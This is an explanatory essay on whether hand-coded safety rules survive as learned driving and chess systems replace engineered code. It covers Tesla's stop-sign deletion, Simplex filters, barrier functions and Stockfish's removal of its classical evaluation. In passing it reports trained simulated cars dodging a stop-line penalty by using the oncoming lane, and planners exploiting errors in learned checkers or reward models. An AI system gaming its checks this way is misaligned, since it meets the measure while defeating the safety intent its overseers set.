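# Do hand-coded safety constraints survive when learned components replace engineered rules?

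## What hand-coded safety constraints are and what can happen to them

Hand-coded safety constraints are rules that engineers write explicitly into a machine's software, as program code, a grammar or a table, to prevent a harmful output or state, even if the machine performs less well as a result. An example is a line in a self-driving car's program that makes the car stop fully at every stop sign. Speech recognisers, game-playing programs and controllers for vehicles and industrial plant once consisted largely of hand-coded rules. Engineers have since discarded a great many of these rules and handed much of the work to learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error. Most of the hand-coded rules were meant to make the machine better at its job, but some were meant to keep it from doing damage, and the removal of the first kind does not imply the removal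 of the second.

### Three kinds of rule in one program

Tesla's driver-assistance software was once a mixture of this kind. Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk, quoted in Greenspun (2023), lists some of the software's rules: stop when the light is red, stay in the middle of the lane markers, do not cross double yellow lines into oncoming traffic, enter an intersection only when no car is coming fast enough to hit you. Engineers wrote and updated hundreds of thousands of lines of C++ to apply them.

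Keeping to the middle of the lane is mostly a competence rule, one that makes the system perform its task better. The chess equivalent is an evaluation term, a line of code in an engine such as Stockfish that adds a fraction of a point for, say, a rook on an open file. If the term is wrong, the only result is worse chess. Waiting for crossing traffic is a safety constraint. It slows the car down, and the engineer who wrote it accepted that delay.

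A program may also contain the rules that define its domain, such as which chess moves are legal. In simulated driving, the closest equivalent is physics. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) reports that early versions of its trained simulated drivers took sharp curves at speeds no real car could hold. After the researchers added a friction limit to the simulator, cars that entered a bend too fast ran wide.

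Traffic law resembles a domain rule, except that a car can break it and still be driving. The California Vehicle Code's *Section 22450* (2024) requires a driver to stop at the limit line, before the crosswalk if there is no limit line, or at the entrance to the intersecting road if there is neither. An engineer who codes this requirement has to add details the statute leaves out, such as the speed below which a car counts as stopped.

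Hand-coded safety constraints can also be lenient. In October 2020 Tesla released a "rolling stop" function, which let a car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, lists seven conditions for using it. The driver had to have enabled the function, the intersection had to be an all-way stop, and the car had to be already travelling below 5.6 miles per hour. The software had to detect no relevant moving cars and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists, visibility had to be sufficient, and every road entering the intersection had to have a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. If any condition failed, the car stopped completely. Tesla's engineers had therefore hand-coded both an exception to a safety constraint, for convenience, and the safety conditions that limited it.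 Tesla agreed to disable the function after two meetings with the regulator in January 2022, in a recall covering 53,822 vehicles.

### The Bitter Lesson and its examples

The best-known account of why hand-coded rules lose to learning is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019). He argues that general methods that exploit computation are the most effective in the long run, by a large margin, because the price of computation keeps falling exponentially. Researchers tend to work as if their computing power were fixed, so they build their own knowledge of the subject into the program. This helps at first, but then progress levels off, the built-in knowledge starts to hinder further improvement, and someone else breaks through with search and learning on a much larger scale.

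Sutton's examples come from speech recognition, chess, Go and computer vision. In the 1970s DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which are statistical models of sequences, and did far more computation. The statistical entrants won, and deep learning later relied even less on human knowledge and more on computation. The chess system that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 used massive, deep search, which dismayed the many researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. About twenty years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and other features.

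The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He fairly summarised Sutton's claim as one about the best way to build artificial intelligence, namely that more computation and less built-in knowledge has always won. Winning meant stronger play, fewer misheard words or better image recognition, so all of Sutton's examples concern competence rules. His essay contains no example of a safety constraint being kept or discarded. The phonemes and chess heuristics were not there to prevent harm, and the program that beat Kasparov still had to make legal moves.

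Sutton argues for dropping built-in knowledge because it ends up holding performance back. An engineer who adds a safety constraint has already agreed to lose some performance, so a car that drives faster or more smoothly without the rule does not refute it. Sutton also writes that we want agents that can discover as we can, "not which contain what we have discovered", and a broad reading of this would include the stop sign, but his reason is still performance. Whether there are better arguments for removal, from cost or from what a rule can guarantee, is a matter for theory.

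The essay's list of things that engineers should stop building into systems includes space, objects and multiple agents, which are what safety rules are about.

### Structured representations and end-to-end models

A rule in code can refer only to quantities that the program has by name. "Stop fully at a stop sign" requires at least a sign, a distance to the line and a speed. A set of such quantities (objects, lanes, distances) is called a structured representation. *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026), written by the director of onboard autonomy at General Motors, describes the classical design as a chain of stages. The software perceives the objects around the car, predicts how they will move, plans a path and then controls the wheels and brakes. Engineers can inspect what passes between the stages and attach a rule there.

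An end-to-end model has no hand-coded stage between raw input and final output. In a self-driving car, such a model takes in camera images and outputs a steering command or a planned path. The values it computes in between are learned numbers, none of them labeled "stop sign". Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) lists Tesla, Wayve and Waabi among the companies developing such systems.

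Some designs fall in between. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), from the robotaxi company Waymo, describes a system whose components are trained jointly and pass learned numerical codes to each other. The system also produces explicit objects, attributes and road-map elements. Waymo uses the explicit outputs to check planned paths while the car drives, to run simulations and to give feedback in training. An engineer can test the output of even a pure end-to-end model, since a planned path is a list of positions and times, but the test needs another source for the sign's location.

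### One stop sign, four outcomes

When a learned component takes over, engineers can handle the stop-sign rule in four ways. They can delete it. They can keep it as part of an outer envelope, a set of hand-coded limits applied to the learned component's output before the system acts on it. They can transfer it into training as example data, a reward or a penalty. Or they can replace it with a learned checker, a second learned component that judges what the first one proposes.

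Tesla's Full Self-Driving software is the clearest example of hand-coded rules being deleted. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) describes Musk's live-streamed drive with version 12. Musk said that version 11 had over 300,000 lines of C++, that version 12 had basically none of them, and that no line of code told the car to stop at a stop sign. Instead, the network imitated human drivers. At one stop sign, the car slowed, rolled over the painted marker and went on. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said that, according to Tesla's data, only 0.5 percent of people actually stop.

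The Tartu experiment shows in more detail what a driver learns when the rule is missing. Sisask and colleagues did not penalize drivers for crossing stop lines, and their map did not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, which are much more common in Tartu. They reviewed recordings of 117 stop-sign violations. In 62 percent, the car had no other vehicle to deal with. In 24 percent, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign, and in 14 percent it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. They also built 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car behind a stop line. None ended in a collision, and hiding the stop lines from the drivers changed who yielded in only one. The drivers had learned to avoid other cars, which serves much of the purpose of a stop sign but meets very little of its literal requirement.

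An outer envelope acts on the learned component's output without changing the component. A safety filter, which aviation engineers call run-time assurance, enforces the envelope at run time. If the planned path crosses the line without a stop, the filter blocks or changes the path, or hands control of the car to a fallback controller, a simpler program that can be trusted to brake. A filter can also override a path that would have been safe, which is called a false intervention. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) surveys existing methods, including Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for safe planned motion.

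Engineers can move a hand-coded constraint into training in several ways. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) turns the stop-sign rule into a penalty. A simulated car must stay below a threshold speed for a set time before the stop line clears, and it loses 5.0 points if it doesn't. By comparison, it earns 1.0 for reaching a goal and loses 3.0, plus a term that grows with speed, for running a red light. Engineers still wrote the stop-sign rule by hand, but it applies in the simulator, and the finished policy has no fallback planner.

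*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) uses reward. Each traffic rule scores a proposed action as

s = −1 if the action violates the rule, 0 if the rule does not apply, +1 if the action satisfies it.

The reward is the average over the rules that apply, plus a bonus of 0.05 times the fraction satisfied, minus a penalty for departing from what an expert driver did. If four rules apply, an action that satisfies all of them earns 1.05 before the imitation penalty, and one that satisfies three but runs the stop sign earns about 0.54. Running the sign roughly halves the reward, but training can still favour it if the expert ran it too, whereas a rule in an envelope would forbid it.

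Training also teaches a model to avoid the penalty as written, which may not match what the engineers intended. The Tartu researchers penalised cars for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line spanned only the lane entering the intersection. In about 16 percent of the 110 red-light violations they inspected, the car had used the oncoming lane to drive around the line.

The third form is data. Musk said on the same drive that Tesla had trained its system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted, so the company had deleted the rule as code and put it back through training. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works compared with an envelope, in simulation across 29 types of traffic-sign scenario. It tested a learned planner, PlanT-2, first unmodified, then inside hand-coded constraints such as hard braking before a stop line,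 and finally after retraining on successful drives by eight planners under constraints of that kind. The figures give the percentage of runs in which the car obeyed the sign and reached its destination, with collisions in the last column.

| Version of PlanT-2 | Right of way | Speed | Obstacles | Routing | All signs | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sign rules | 5.8 | 29.8 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 5.9 | 43.3 |
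| Hand-coded constraints | 82.6 | 98.0 | 79.6 | 38.8 | 67.3 | 28.5 |
| Retrained on rule-following drives | 57.2 | 96.2 | 90.8 | 58.4 | 72.3 | 12.0 |

The retrained planner does better overall, but the hand-coded constraints score 25 points higher on right of way, where a stop sign would matter most. The retrained planner does better where obeying means finding another way round, perhaps because braking is easier to code as a rule. The comparison is not quite even, because the retrained planner learned from the best drives of all eight planners, not only PlanT-2's. When Smirnova and colleagues deleted the identity of the signs from its input, the retrained planner's compliance fell from 90.3 to 28.9 percent. Here the learned rules needed a structured representation, just as the coded ones did.

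In the remaining case, the checker itself is learned. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate, AI-based layer that tests every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a "hard backstop". In such a design, the stop-sign law is still the standard that paths are checked against, but the checker is at least partly trained. Waymo does not say which checks are hand-coded.

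*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) moves further from hand-coded rules. A model trained on images and text receives the front-camera picture with the planned path drawn on it and estimates whether the path is safe. Because such estimates can be overconfident, the method aims to keep the probability of missing an unsafe path at or below a limit the user sets, α, such as 0.01 (one percent). A coded test of speed at the stop line has no such limit to set, and it fails when perception reports the wrong speed or misses the sign.

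The outcomes can also coexist. According to Agarwal, General Motors uses explicit rules to shape rewards in training and again as guardrails on the finished path.

### What the different kinds of evidence are good for

Theory can establish what follows from stated assumptions, but not whether a given car meets them. Public code histories show when a rule was removed and sometimes why. For closed programs, the evidence has to come from outsiders. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla finished switching away from hand-written commands at the end of September 2024, having converted city driving earlier that year.

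Controlled experiments are the best evidence of cause because the researcher changes one thing at a time, but they require simplifying the situation. The planners in TrafficSignBench received the signs as ready-made data, so they could not misread them, and mostly faced one rule at a time.

Makers know their own systems best, but they are also selling them. Axios points out that the safety standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt favour a company with Waymo's head start. Field trials and fleet records cover real roads and weather, but as evidence they are limited because drivers choose when to switch the system on. Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety dossier for European approval, acknowledges that its fleet comparisons are observational associations, not causal estimates.

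Accident investigations and recalls describe actual failures in detail but don't establish how rare those failures are. They can also show that a repair was too narrow. A year after Tesla agreed to disable the rolling stop, Fortune (2023) reported a recall of 362,758 Teslas, and failure to stop completely was again among the examples. Standards and regulations specify what a maker has to demonstrate, which may differ from what the software does. Makers can also ask for exemptions, as Tesla does in its dossier, arguing that a learned driving system is incompatible with "rules-based, deterministic regulations".

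## Theoretical arguments for removal and for retention

Control engineers knew how to put trusted limits around an untrusted program before that program was commonly a neural network. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha (2001) described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Sha was concerned with ordinary software that had grown too complex to verify. In a dissertation at Sha's university, Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex more generally as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

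### The Simplex architecture

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting example. Engineers have Bubble Sort, which is slow but formally verified, and a much faster program that nobody has managed to verify. They let the fast program rearrange the list, but only through a small verified component that stops it from changing, adding or deleting items. When the fast program finishes, a checker goes through the list once to see whether it is in order. If it isn't, or if a timer runs out first, Bubble Sort sorts the list, so the output is always correctly sorted whatever the fast program does.

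Machines that move are harder, because there is often no quick test of whether a command is correct. Sha's solution is to ask for less: a command may go ahead as long as a simple controller could still recover from the state it leads to. The architecture has an unverified high-performance controller, a verified fallback controller and a decision module. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the basic algorithm, which repeats many times a second:

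1. The high-performance controller proposes a command.
2. The decision module predicts the state that the command would produce at the next step.
3. If the fallback controller could keep the machine safe from that state onward, the command passes unchanged.
4. If not, the machine carries out the fallback controller's command instead.

The proof of safety is by induction. The machine starts in a recoverable state, and every command that passes the check or comes from the fallback controller leads to another recoverable state, so the machine never leaves the recoverable set. The proof does not depend on how the high-performance controller works. It could be a neural network or a person, and one of Sha's examples is a hospital patient pressing a button for more morphine.

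A state is recoverable only if the fallback controller can still keep the machine safe from there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't crashed yet but which no controller can save. The decision module therefore has to switch to the fallback controller well before the accident, and the engineers have to know where the set of recoverable states ends. They can calculate its boundary in advance, or the decision module can simulate the fallback controller at every step and check that it reaches a safe stop. With simulation, even the fallback controller can be unverified, because if it fails to find a new safe path, the machine follows the last one that passed the check.

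The design still needs some trusted parts. Sha lists three requirements: faults in the complex software must not corrupt the simple component, the simple component must run on time, and it must work despite every fault the designers assumed possible.

### The braking rule and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the recoverable set has a simple form. Suppose that the car is travelling at speed v, takes a time τ to react and then slows at a steady rate b. It can stop in time only if its distance d from the obstacle satisfies

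d ≥ vτ + v²/(2b).

The first term is the distance covered before the brakes act, and the second is the braking distance. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the rule requires 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 metres. A Simplex filter would leave the learned component in control until its next command would break this rule, and would then brake.

The rule is correct, but the car has to apply it to a measured distance. If perception reports the obstacle 10 percent too far away, the filter starts to respond when the reported distance is 43.3 metres and the true distance is 39.4. The car covers 10 metres before the brakes act and has 29.4 metres left, so it hits the obstacle at

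√(20² − 2 × 6 × 29.4) ≈ 6.9 m/s,

or about 25 km/h. An error of 3.9 metres leaves the car with a third of its original speed because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres. Even a 5 percent error would mean an impact at about 5 m/s. Engineers who know that the error never exceeds 10 percent can require a reported distance of 47.7 metres, which restores the guarantee, but the car then brakes too early whenever the measurement is right.

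*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) extends the rule to moving traffic. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, comes from the driver-assistance company Mobileye and aims to ensure that a car never causes an accident. It doesn't guarantee that the car will never be in one, since a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop others from hitting it. The model turns five common-sense rules into formulas: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't take right of way that others haven't given, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

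For one car following another in a lane, the minimum safe gap is

d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if that comes out negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is the most it may accelerate during that time, b is the least it will then brake, and B is the most the front car will brake. With a stationary car ahead and no acceleration, this is the simple braking rule. If the rear car might accelerate at 2 m/s² while it responds, the required gap grows from 43.3 to 47.0 metres. If the front car is also moving at 20 m/s and brakes at no more than 8 m/s², it needs 25 metres to stop, so a gap of 22 metres is enough.

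Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car obeying this rule never hits the car in front, provided that the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. In the last example, if the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops five metres sooner and the rear car may hit it at about 7.7 m/s. A higher B would cover this case but lengthen every gap. If B were infinite, the car would have to treat all moving traffic as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to help choose these values, which are a compromise between caution and usable driving.

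### Adjusting a command instead of replacing it

A basic Simplex filter either accepts a command or replaces it completely, so a passenger may feel a sudden full brake. Control barrier functions allow a more gradual correction. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed the method with cars in view, and Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, survey the theory. Engineers choose a function h(x) of the machine's state x that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in all others. For the braking rule, a natural choice is the spare distance:

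h = d − vτ − v²/(2b).

The filter then requires every command to satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function that equals zero when h does. When the car has plenty of spare distance, a command may use it up quickly. As h shrinks, the permitted rate shrinks too, and at h = 0 the spare distance may not fall at all. If the learned command u_L already satisfies the condition, it passes unchanged. Otherwise the filter finds the closest command that does, by solving

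minimise ½‖u − u_L‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

In the braking example, the command is a single number, the acceleration, so the solution is an upper limit on it. With α(h) = kh, that limit is (kh − v)/(τ + v/b). The table gives this limit at 20 m/s with k = 1 per second.

| Distance to obstacle (m) | Spare distance h (m) | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 73.3 | 30 | +2.6 |
| 63.3 | 20 | 0 |
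| 53.3 | 10 | −2.6 |
| 43.3 | 0 | −5.2 |

If the learned component commands +1 m/s² at 73.3 metres, the barrier filter does nothing. At 53.3 metres, it changes the same command to gentle braking. A Simplex filter would not act until about 43.3 metres, and would then brake at the full 6 m/s². A larger k makes the barrier filter act later and more sharply. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar adjustment for another family of filters, which usually act only at the boundary of the safe set.

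Ames, Coogan and colleagues prove that any sufficiently smooth controller satisfying the condition keeps the machine in the safe set. The condition also drives the machine back if noise or a modelling error pushes it out. However, the proof assumes that the machine can carry out the corrected command. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, note that the optimisation problem may have no solution when safety requirements conflict with actuator limits. For example, a car on ice might need to brake at 5.2 m/s² when its tyres can manage only 2 m/s².

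### What a constraint costs

These methods show that engineers can keep a constraint around almost any learned component, but not that they should. One reason to remove it is performance. Let J(π) be the average score of a driving policy π. The best policy that obeys a constraint can't score higher than the best policy overall:

max J(π) over policies that obey the constraint ≤ max J(π) over all policies.

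Adding a constraint lowers the best achievable performance unless one of the best policies already obeys it. A rule can still help a weak driver. In TrafficSignBench, for example, hand-coded sign rules reduced PlanT-2's collisions. But as the learned component approaches the best possible policy, the rule can only hold it back or make no difference, which is roughly the plateau Sutton describes.

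A filter added after training can do more harm than the inequality suggests. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) starts from a controller that always brings a machine to its target, and shows that with a filter added, the machine may stop in the wrong place, go round in a loop or wander off without limit. For example, a robot may be heading for a target directly behind a round pillar. The filter removes all motion towards the pillar, and the robot has no other motion, so it stops. A robot trained with the filter in place might learn to go round the pillar, though Hobbs and colleagues describe the right way to include filters in training as an open research question.

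The main reply is that J is an average, while engineers choose safety constraints to prevent rare, severe harm. Suppose a learned driver issues one dangerous command per 10 million km. A million km of training data then has about a 90 percent chance of containing no example. Without an example, the driver learns nothing about the danger, and a heavier penalty won't help because nothing triggers it. A developer who compares average scores with and without the constraint will see how much it lowers the score but not the harm it prevents.

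Simulation can supply more rare events, but they have to match the ones that would occur on real roads. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a simulator may predict one policy's accident rate accurately and still be wrong about the next policy's. The new policy might do something odd that confuses human drivers, and the simulator doesn't model that confusion.

If the score J counted every injury at its true severity and frequency, a constraint that lowered J would be a bad constraint. The disagreement is about whether anyone can measure such a score. This was easy in chess and Go, where only the result of the game counts, but nobody has a comparable score for driving.

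### False interventions

A constraint that is worth having at first can become a nuisance as the learned component improves. The table illustrates this with a hypothetical filter that makes one false intervention per 10,000 km and catches 90 percent of dangerous commands. It compares the filter's record over 10 million km when paired with a weaker and a stronger learned driver.

| Over 10 million km | One dangerous command per 100,000 km | One dangerous command per 10 million km |
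|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands | 100 | 1 |
| Caught by the filter | 90 | 0.9 |
| Missed by the filter | 10 | 0.1 |
| False interventions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| False interventions per catch | 11 | 1,111 |

The same filter's interventions are justified about 8 percent of the time with the weaker driver and less than 0.1 percent of the time with the stronger one. Passengers riding with the stronger driver would experience the filter almost entirely as a fault.

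A better learned component can make a useful filter harmful, depending on how much harm each false intervention does. If a false intervention causes only a second of discomfort and a catch prevents a serious crash, the filter is worth keeping even at 1,111 false interventions per catch. But hard braking for no reason can cause a crash when another car is close behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call such a false alarm a "safety-critical ghost". If every dangerous command would have ended in a crash, the filter does more harm than good when more than one in 1,111 false interventions causes an equally bad crash. If only one dangerous command in ten would have ended in a crash, the limit is one in 11,111.

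People may also remove the filter themselves. Hobbs and colleagues report that while engineers were developing a ground-collision avoidance system for fighter jets, one pilot said a single false manoeuvre would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Engineers can accept many more false alarms from a lift door, because failing to detect a person is dangerous, while reopening for no reason is only annoying.

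The argument for removal is weakest in assuming a fixed rate of one false intervention per 10,000 km. That assumption is reasonable for perception errors, such as a ghost object in the road, which a better planner wouldn't prevent. It is less reasonable when the filter intervenes because the learned component has driven close to the limit, since a better component can leave more room. Engineers can also improve the filter's sensors or place its limits closer to the true boundary. To keep the ratio at 11 to one with the stronger learned component, they would have to cut false interventions to one per million km. The argument is therefore strongest against a filter that stays the same while the learned component improves.

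### Rules that lose their variables

A constraint can also disappear without anyone deciding that it isn't worth keeping. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, for example, converts a car's position into its distance along the centre of the lane and its sideways offset as a fraction of the lane's width. If engineers delete the lane detector because an end-to-end model drives better without it, the system no longer has the lane position it needs to check a rule such as "stay in the lane".

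Even the braking rule needs some of this information. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car travelling at 30 m/s with a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead. The car has to start braking at 3 m/s² or more at once if the vehicle is in its lane, but can carry on if the vehicle is at the side of the road. The two positions may be only five metres apart, so a position error of 3.3 percent of the distance can change whether the car needs to brake hard.

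Engineers can keep a separate perception system just for the filter, but they have to pay for and maintain something the driving model no longer uses. They can also require the model to output a structured representation alongside its planned path, as Waymo does. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) favour explicit representations, with a Simplex filter checking the system while it runs, in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. They also want the perception system to report when it can't identify something, so that rules aren't applied to guesses as if they were facts. Their paper is a research agenda, not a test of a finished system.

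Some rules may survive if they are restated in simpler terms. A radar can measure the distance and closing speed of something directly ahead without identifying it, and an emergency braking rule needs little else. Rules about stop signs or right of way can't be simplified in this way, because these are human conventions that a program has to recognise before it can apply them. Rules about physics will therefore probably outlast rules about conventions as structured representations disappear.

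### Verifying small rules

Retaining a small rule also lets engineers verify it completely. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a filter doesn't become harder to verify as the learned component grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to verify the filter again each time they retrain that component. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with continuous motion, to prove that the car-following part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety avoids collisions. The proof also carries over to Python code that the researchers derived from the formal model. According to Zheng and colleagues, formally verifying large foundation models directly raises severe problems of scale and of specifying what to prove.

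The alternative is to test the whole system on the road, which takes a very long time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye put the chance of a fatal accident at one in a million per hour of human driving and argue that society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. If a car has a small probability p of failing each hour, it has about a 37 percent chance of showing no failures in a test of 1/p hours. At 30 miles per hour, it would therefore take more than 30 million miles to demonstrate human-level safety and more than 30 billion to demonstrate their target. Waymo's fleet has now driven over 200 million miles, well past the first figure but less than 1 percent of the second. The Mobileye researchers also think a change to the planning software would restart the count. Their arithmetic doesn't depend on Mobileye's interest in promoting its own safety model.

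Proofs have limits too. The proof of a braking rule covers the rule and a model of the car, but not whether perception reports the right distance. Proofs also become harder as the machine gets more complicated. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that most methods for constructing safe controllers have to handle an explosion in the number of states and suffer large approximation errors when there are many variables. A verified fallback controller is therefore likely to do something simple, such as stop. Hobbs and colleagues raise the question "who checks the checker?" and report that one answer is to keep the switching logic and the backup actions simple enough to verify.

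### When independent failures multiply

An imperfect filter can still help. If the learned driver issues one dangerous command per 10 million km and the filter misses one in ten, a dangerous command gets through once per 100 million km. This calculation holds only if the filter is no more likely to fail when the driver does.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues work out a similar case for perception. Three sensing systems vote on whether a situation is dangerous. Each misses a danger with probability at most p, and raises a false alarm with probability at most p. Any two make the same kind of error together at most c times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The probability that the vote is wrong is then at most

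6cp².

If errors are fully independent, c is 1, and a target of one error in a billion requires p to be about 1.3 in 100,000. Engineers could test for that with roughly 100,000 hours of data per system instead of a billion. If one system's errors always coincide with another's, c rises to 1/p and the limit becomes 6p, so the extra systems don't help.

In the braking example, a filter that reads the same wrong distance as the learned driver will approve the driver's mistake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues avoid this by using different sensors. Radar works in bad weather, but metal objects can confuse it, while cameras have roughly the opposite weakness. Using different software as well may not be enough. Sha (2001) questions the widespread belief that software diversity makes a system robust, and proposes keeping one part simple instead. A hand-coded rule tends to fail for different reasons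 from a neural network, usually because one of its assumptions is false. A learned checker trained on the same data as the driver is more likely to fail in the same situations.

### Sutton's critics and safety that scales with computation

Sutton's essay predicts which methods will win in the long run, but engineers have to choose methods for the cars they are building now. Michael Nielsen, who describes himself as an interested non-expert outsider, objects to Sutton's word "ultimately", which could mean five years or a hundred. He points out that Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov, examined about 200 million positions a second but also used roughly 8,000 evaluation features, many of them drawn from expert knowledge. He guesses, admittedly without evidence, that a self-taught program like AlphaZero would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. Hybrids of learning and built-in knowledge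 often win in the meantime, so a hand-coded rule may be the best choice for years even if Sutton is right about the long run.

Nielsen also notes that engineers did not build operating systems or pocket calculators by training neural networks. He quotes Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, who suggests that Sutton's lesson applies more where "domain knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically". The argument for using a learned component is therefore much stronger for predicting whether a pedestrian is about to step into the road than for calculating stopping distance, which is easy to express mathematically.

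*The Sweet Lesson*, an essay on AI safety, draws a different conclusion from Sutton, that safety methods should improve with more computation. One of its examples is debate between AI assistants, where longer debates should give people more confidence that the answers are honest. Another is a guardrail proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose estimate of the risk of catastrophe should approach the correct one as computing power grows. A learned checker looks promising by this standard, but the braking rule doesn't, because more computation wouldn't change its answer of 43.3 metres.

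A comment below the essay describes a danger in learned checkers. When developers train a model against a learned reward, the measured reward keeps rising, but the true reward eventually falls as the model exploits errors in the measure. Larger reward models reduce the gap between the two. A planner trained against a learned checker could exploit the checker's errors in the same way. Hand-coded penalties can be exploited too, as when the simulated cars in Tartu drove around the stop line.

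A fixed rule can also benefit from more computation. A Simplex filter that simulates its fallback controller can use the extra computation to look further ahead, so it recognises more states as recoverable and intervenes less often. Hobbs and colleagues warn, however, that longer predictions are more sensitive to noise. More computation can also help by improving perception. If it removed the 10 percent error in distance in the braking example, the filter would no longer need its 47.7-metre threshold and could brake 4.3 metres later.

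## Code histories of a chess engine and a driver-assistance system

The developers of the chess engine Stockfish and of comma.ai's driver-assistance program, openpilot, publish every change to their code, usually with a reason. Their records show what happened to particular hand-coded rules once a learned component could do the same job. Stockfish's developers deleted a large body of hand-coded chess knowledge even though it was still making the engine slightly stronger. Between 2022 and 2026, comma.ai deleted most of openpilot's hand-coded driving rules but kept a small set of limits on what the software can make the car do.

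### Stockfish's two evaluations

A chess engine looks ahead through possible moves and scores each position it reaches. Until 2020, Stockfish calculated that score with its classical evaluation, a formula that experts built by hand from chess concepts and tuned in test games. On 6 August 2020, its developers added an alternative called NNUE, a neural network that computes the score from basic facts about the position. Contributors trained the network on evaluations of millions of positions. Its design came from programs for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. NNUE runs quickly on an ordinary processor because a typical move changes only part of the network's calculation.

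Developers compare versions of Stockfish by playing them against each other and converting the result into Elo points, the usual scale of chess strength. If a version scores a share s of the available points, with a draw counting as half, its advantage is

400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s)).

In 60,000 fast games, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. It scored 63 percent of the points, a gain of about 93 Elo. In a test of 40,000 games with more time and more processor threads, the gain was 89 Elo. Even so, the developers left the network off by default at first, and users who wanted it had to download it separately.

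Stockfish 12 was the first full release to include the network. From then on, the developers kept the classical evaluation in what they called frozen form. They hoped its ideas might provide further inputs to the network or help the search, but this never happened. After five releases, they deleted it in a code change titled *Remove classical evaluation*. By then it was used only to score positions where one side was so far ahead in material that a quick, rough score was better than a slow, accurate one.

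The developers tested the engine without the old code in three matches of 100,000 games each:

| Match | Won | Lost | Drawn | Share of points | Elo change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24,916 | 25,592 | 49,492 | 49.66% | −2.35 ± 1.1 |
| 2 | 25,010 | 25,512 | 49,478 | 49.75% | −1.74 ± 1.0 |
| 3 | 25,673 | 26,162 | 48,165 | 49.76% | −1.70 ± 0.9 |

All three margins of error exclude zero, so the deletion weakened the engine, by an average of about 0.28 points per 100 games.

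### Why the maintainers accepted a weaker engine

The classical evaluation made up roughly 25 percent of Stockfish's code, and the maintainers saw little need to keep maintaining it for 2 Elo. They expected the loss from removing it to shrink when the engine had more time per move. They also thought that removing it might lead someone to develop a faster, less accurate network for the positions it had handled.

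The next release, Stockfish 16.1, was the first without the classical evaluation. It has a second neural network that quickly scores easily decided positions. It is up to 27 Elo stronger than Stockfish 16, but the main network also changed, so the gain can't be attributed to removing the classical evaluation.

Sutton's argument from performance doesn't explain this deletion, because the classical evaluation still helped slightly when the maintainers removed it. They removed it because maintaining it took time. The same reason could apply to a safety constraint, since someone has to maintain its code whether or not it slows the machine down. But the maintainers could measure the lost playing strength to within about one Elo point, and losing a few more chess games hurt nobody. Developers can't crash 100,000 cars to measure how much a safety constraint helps.

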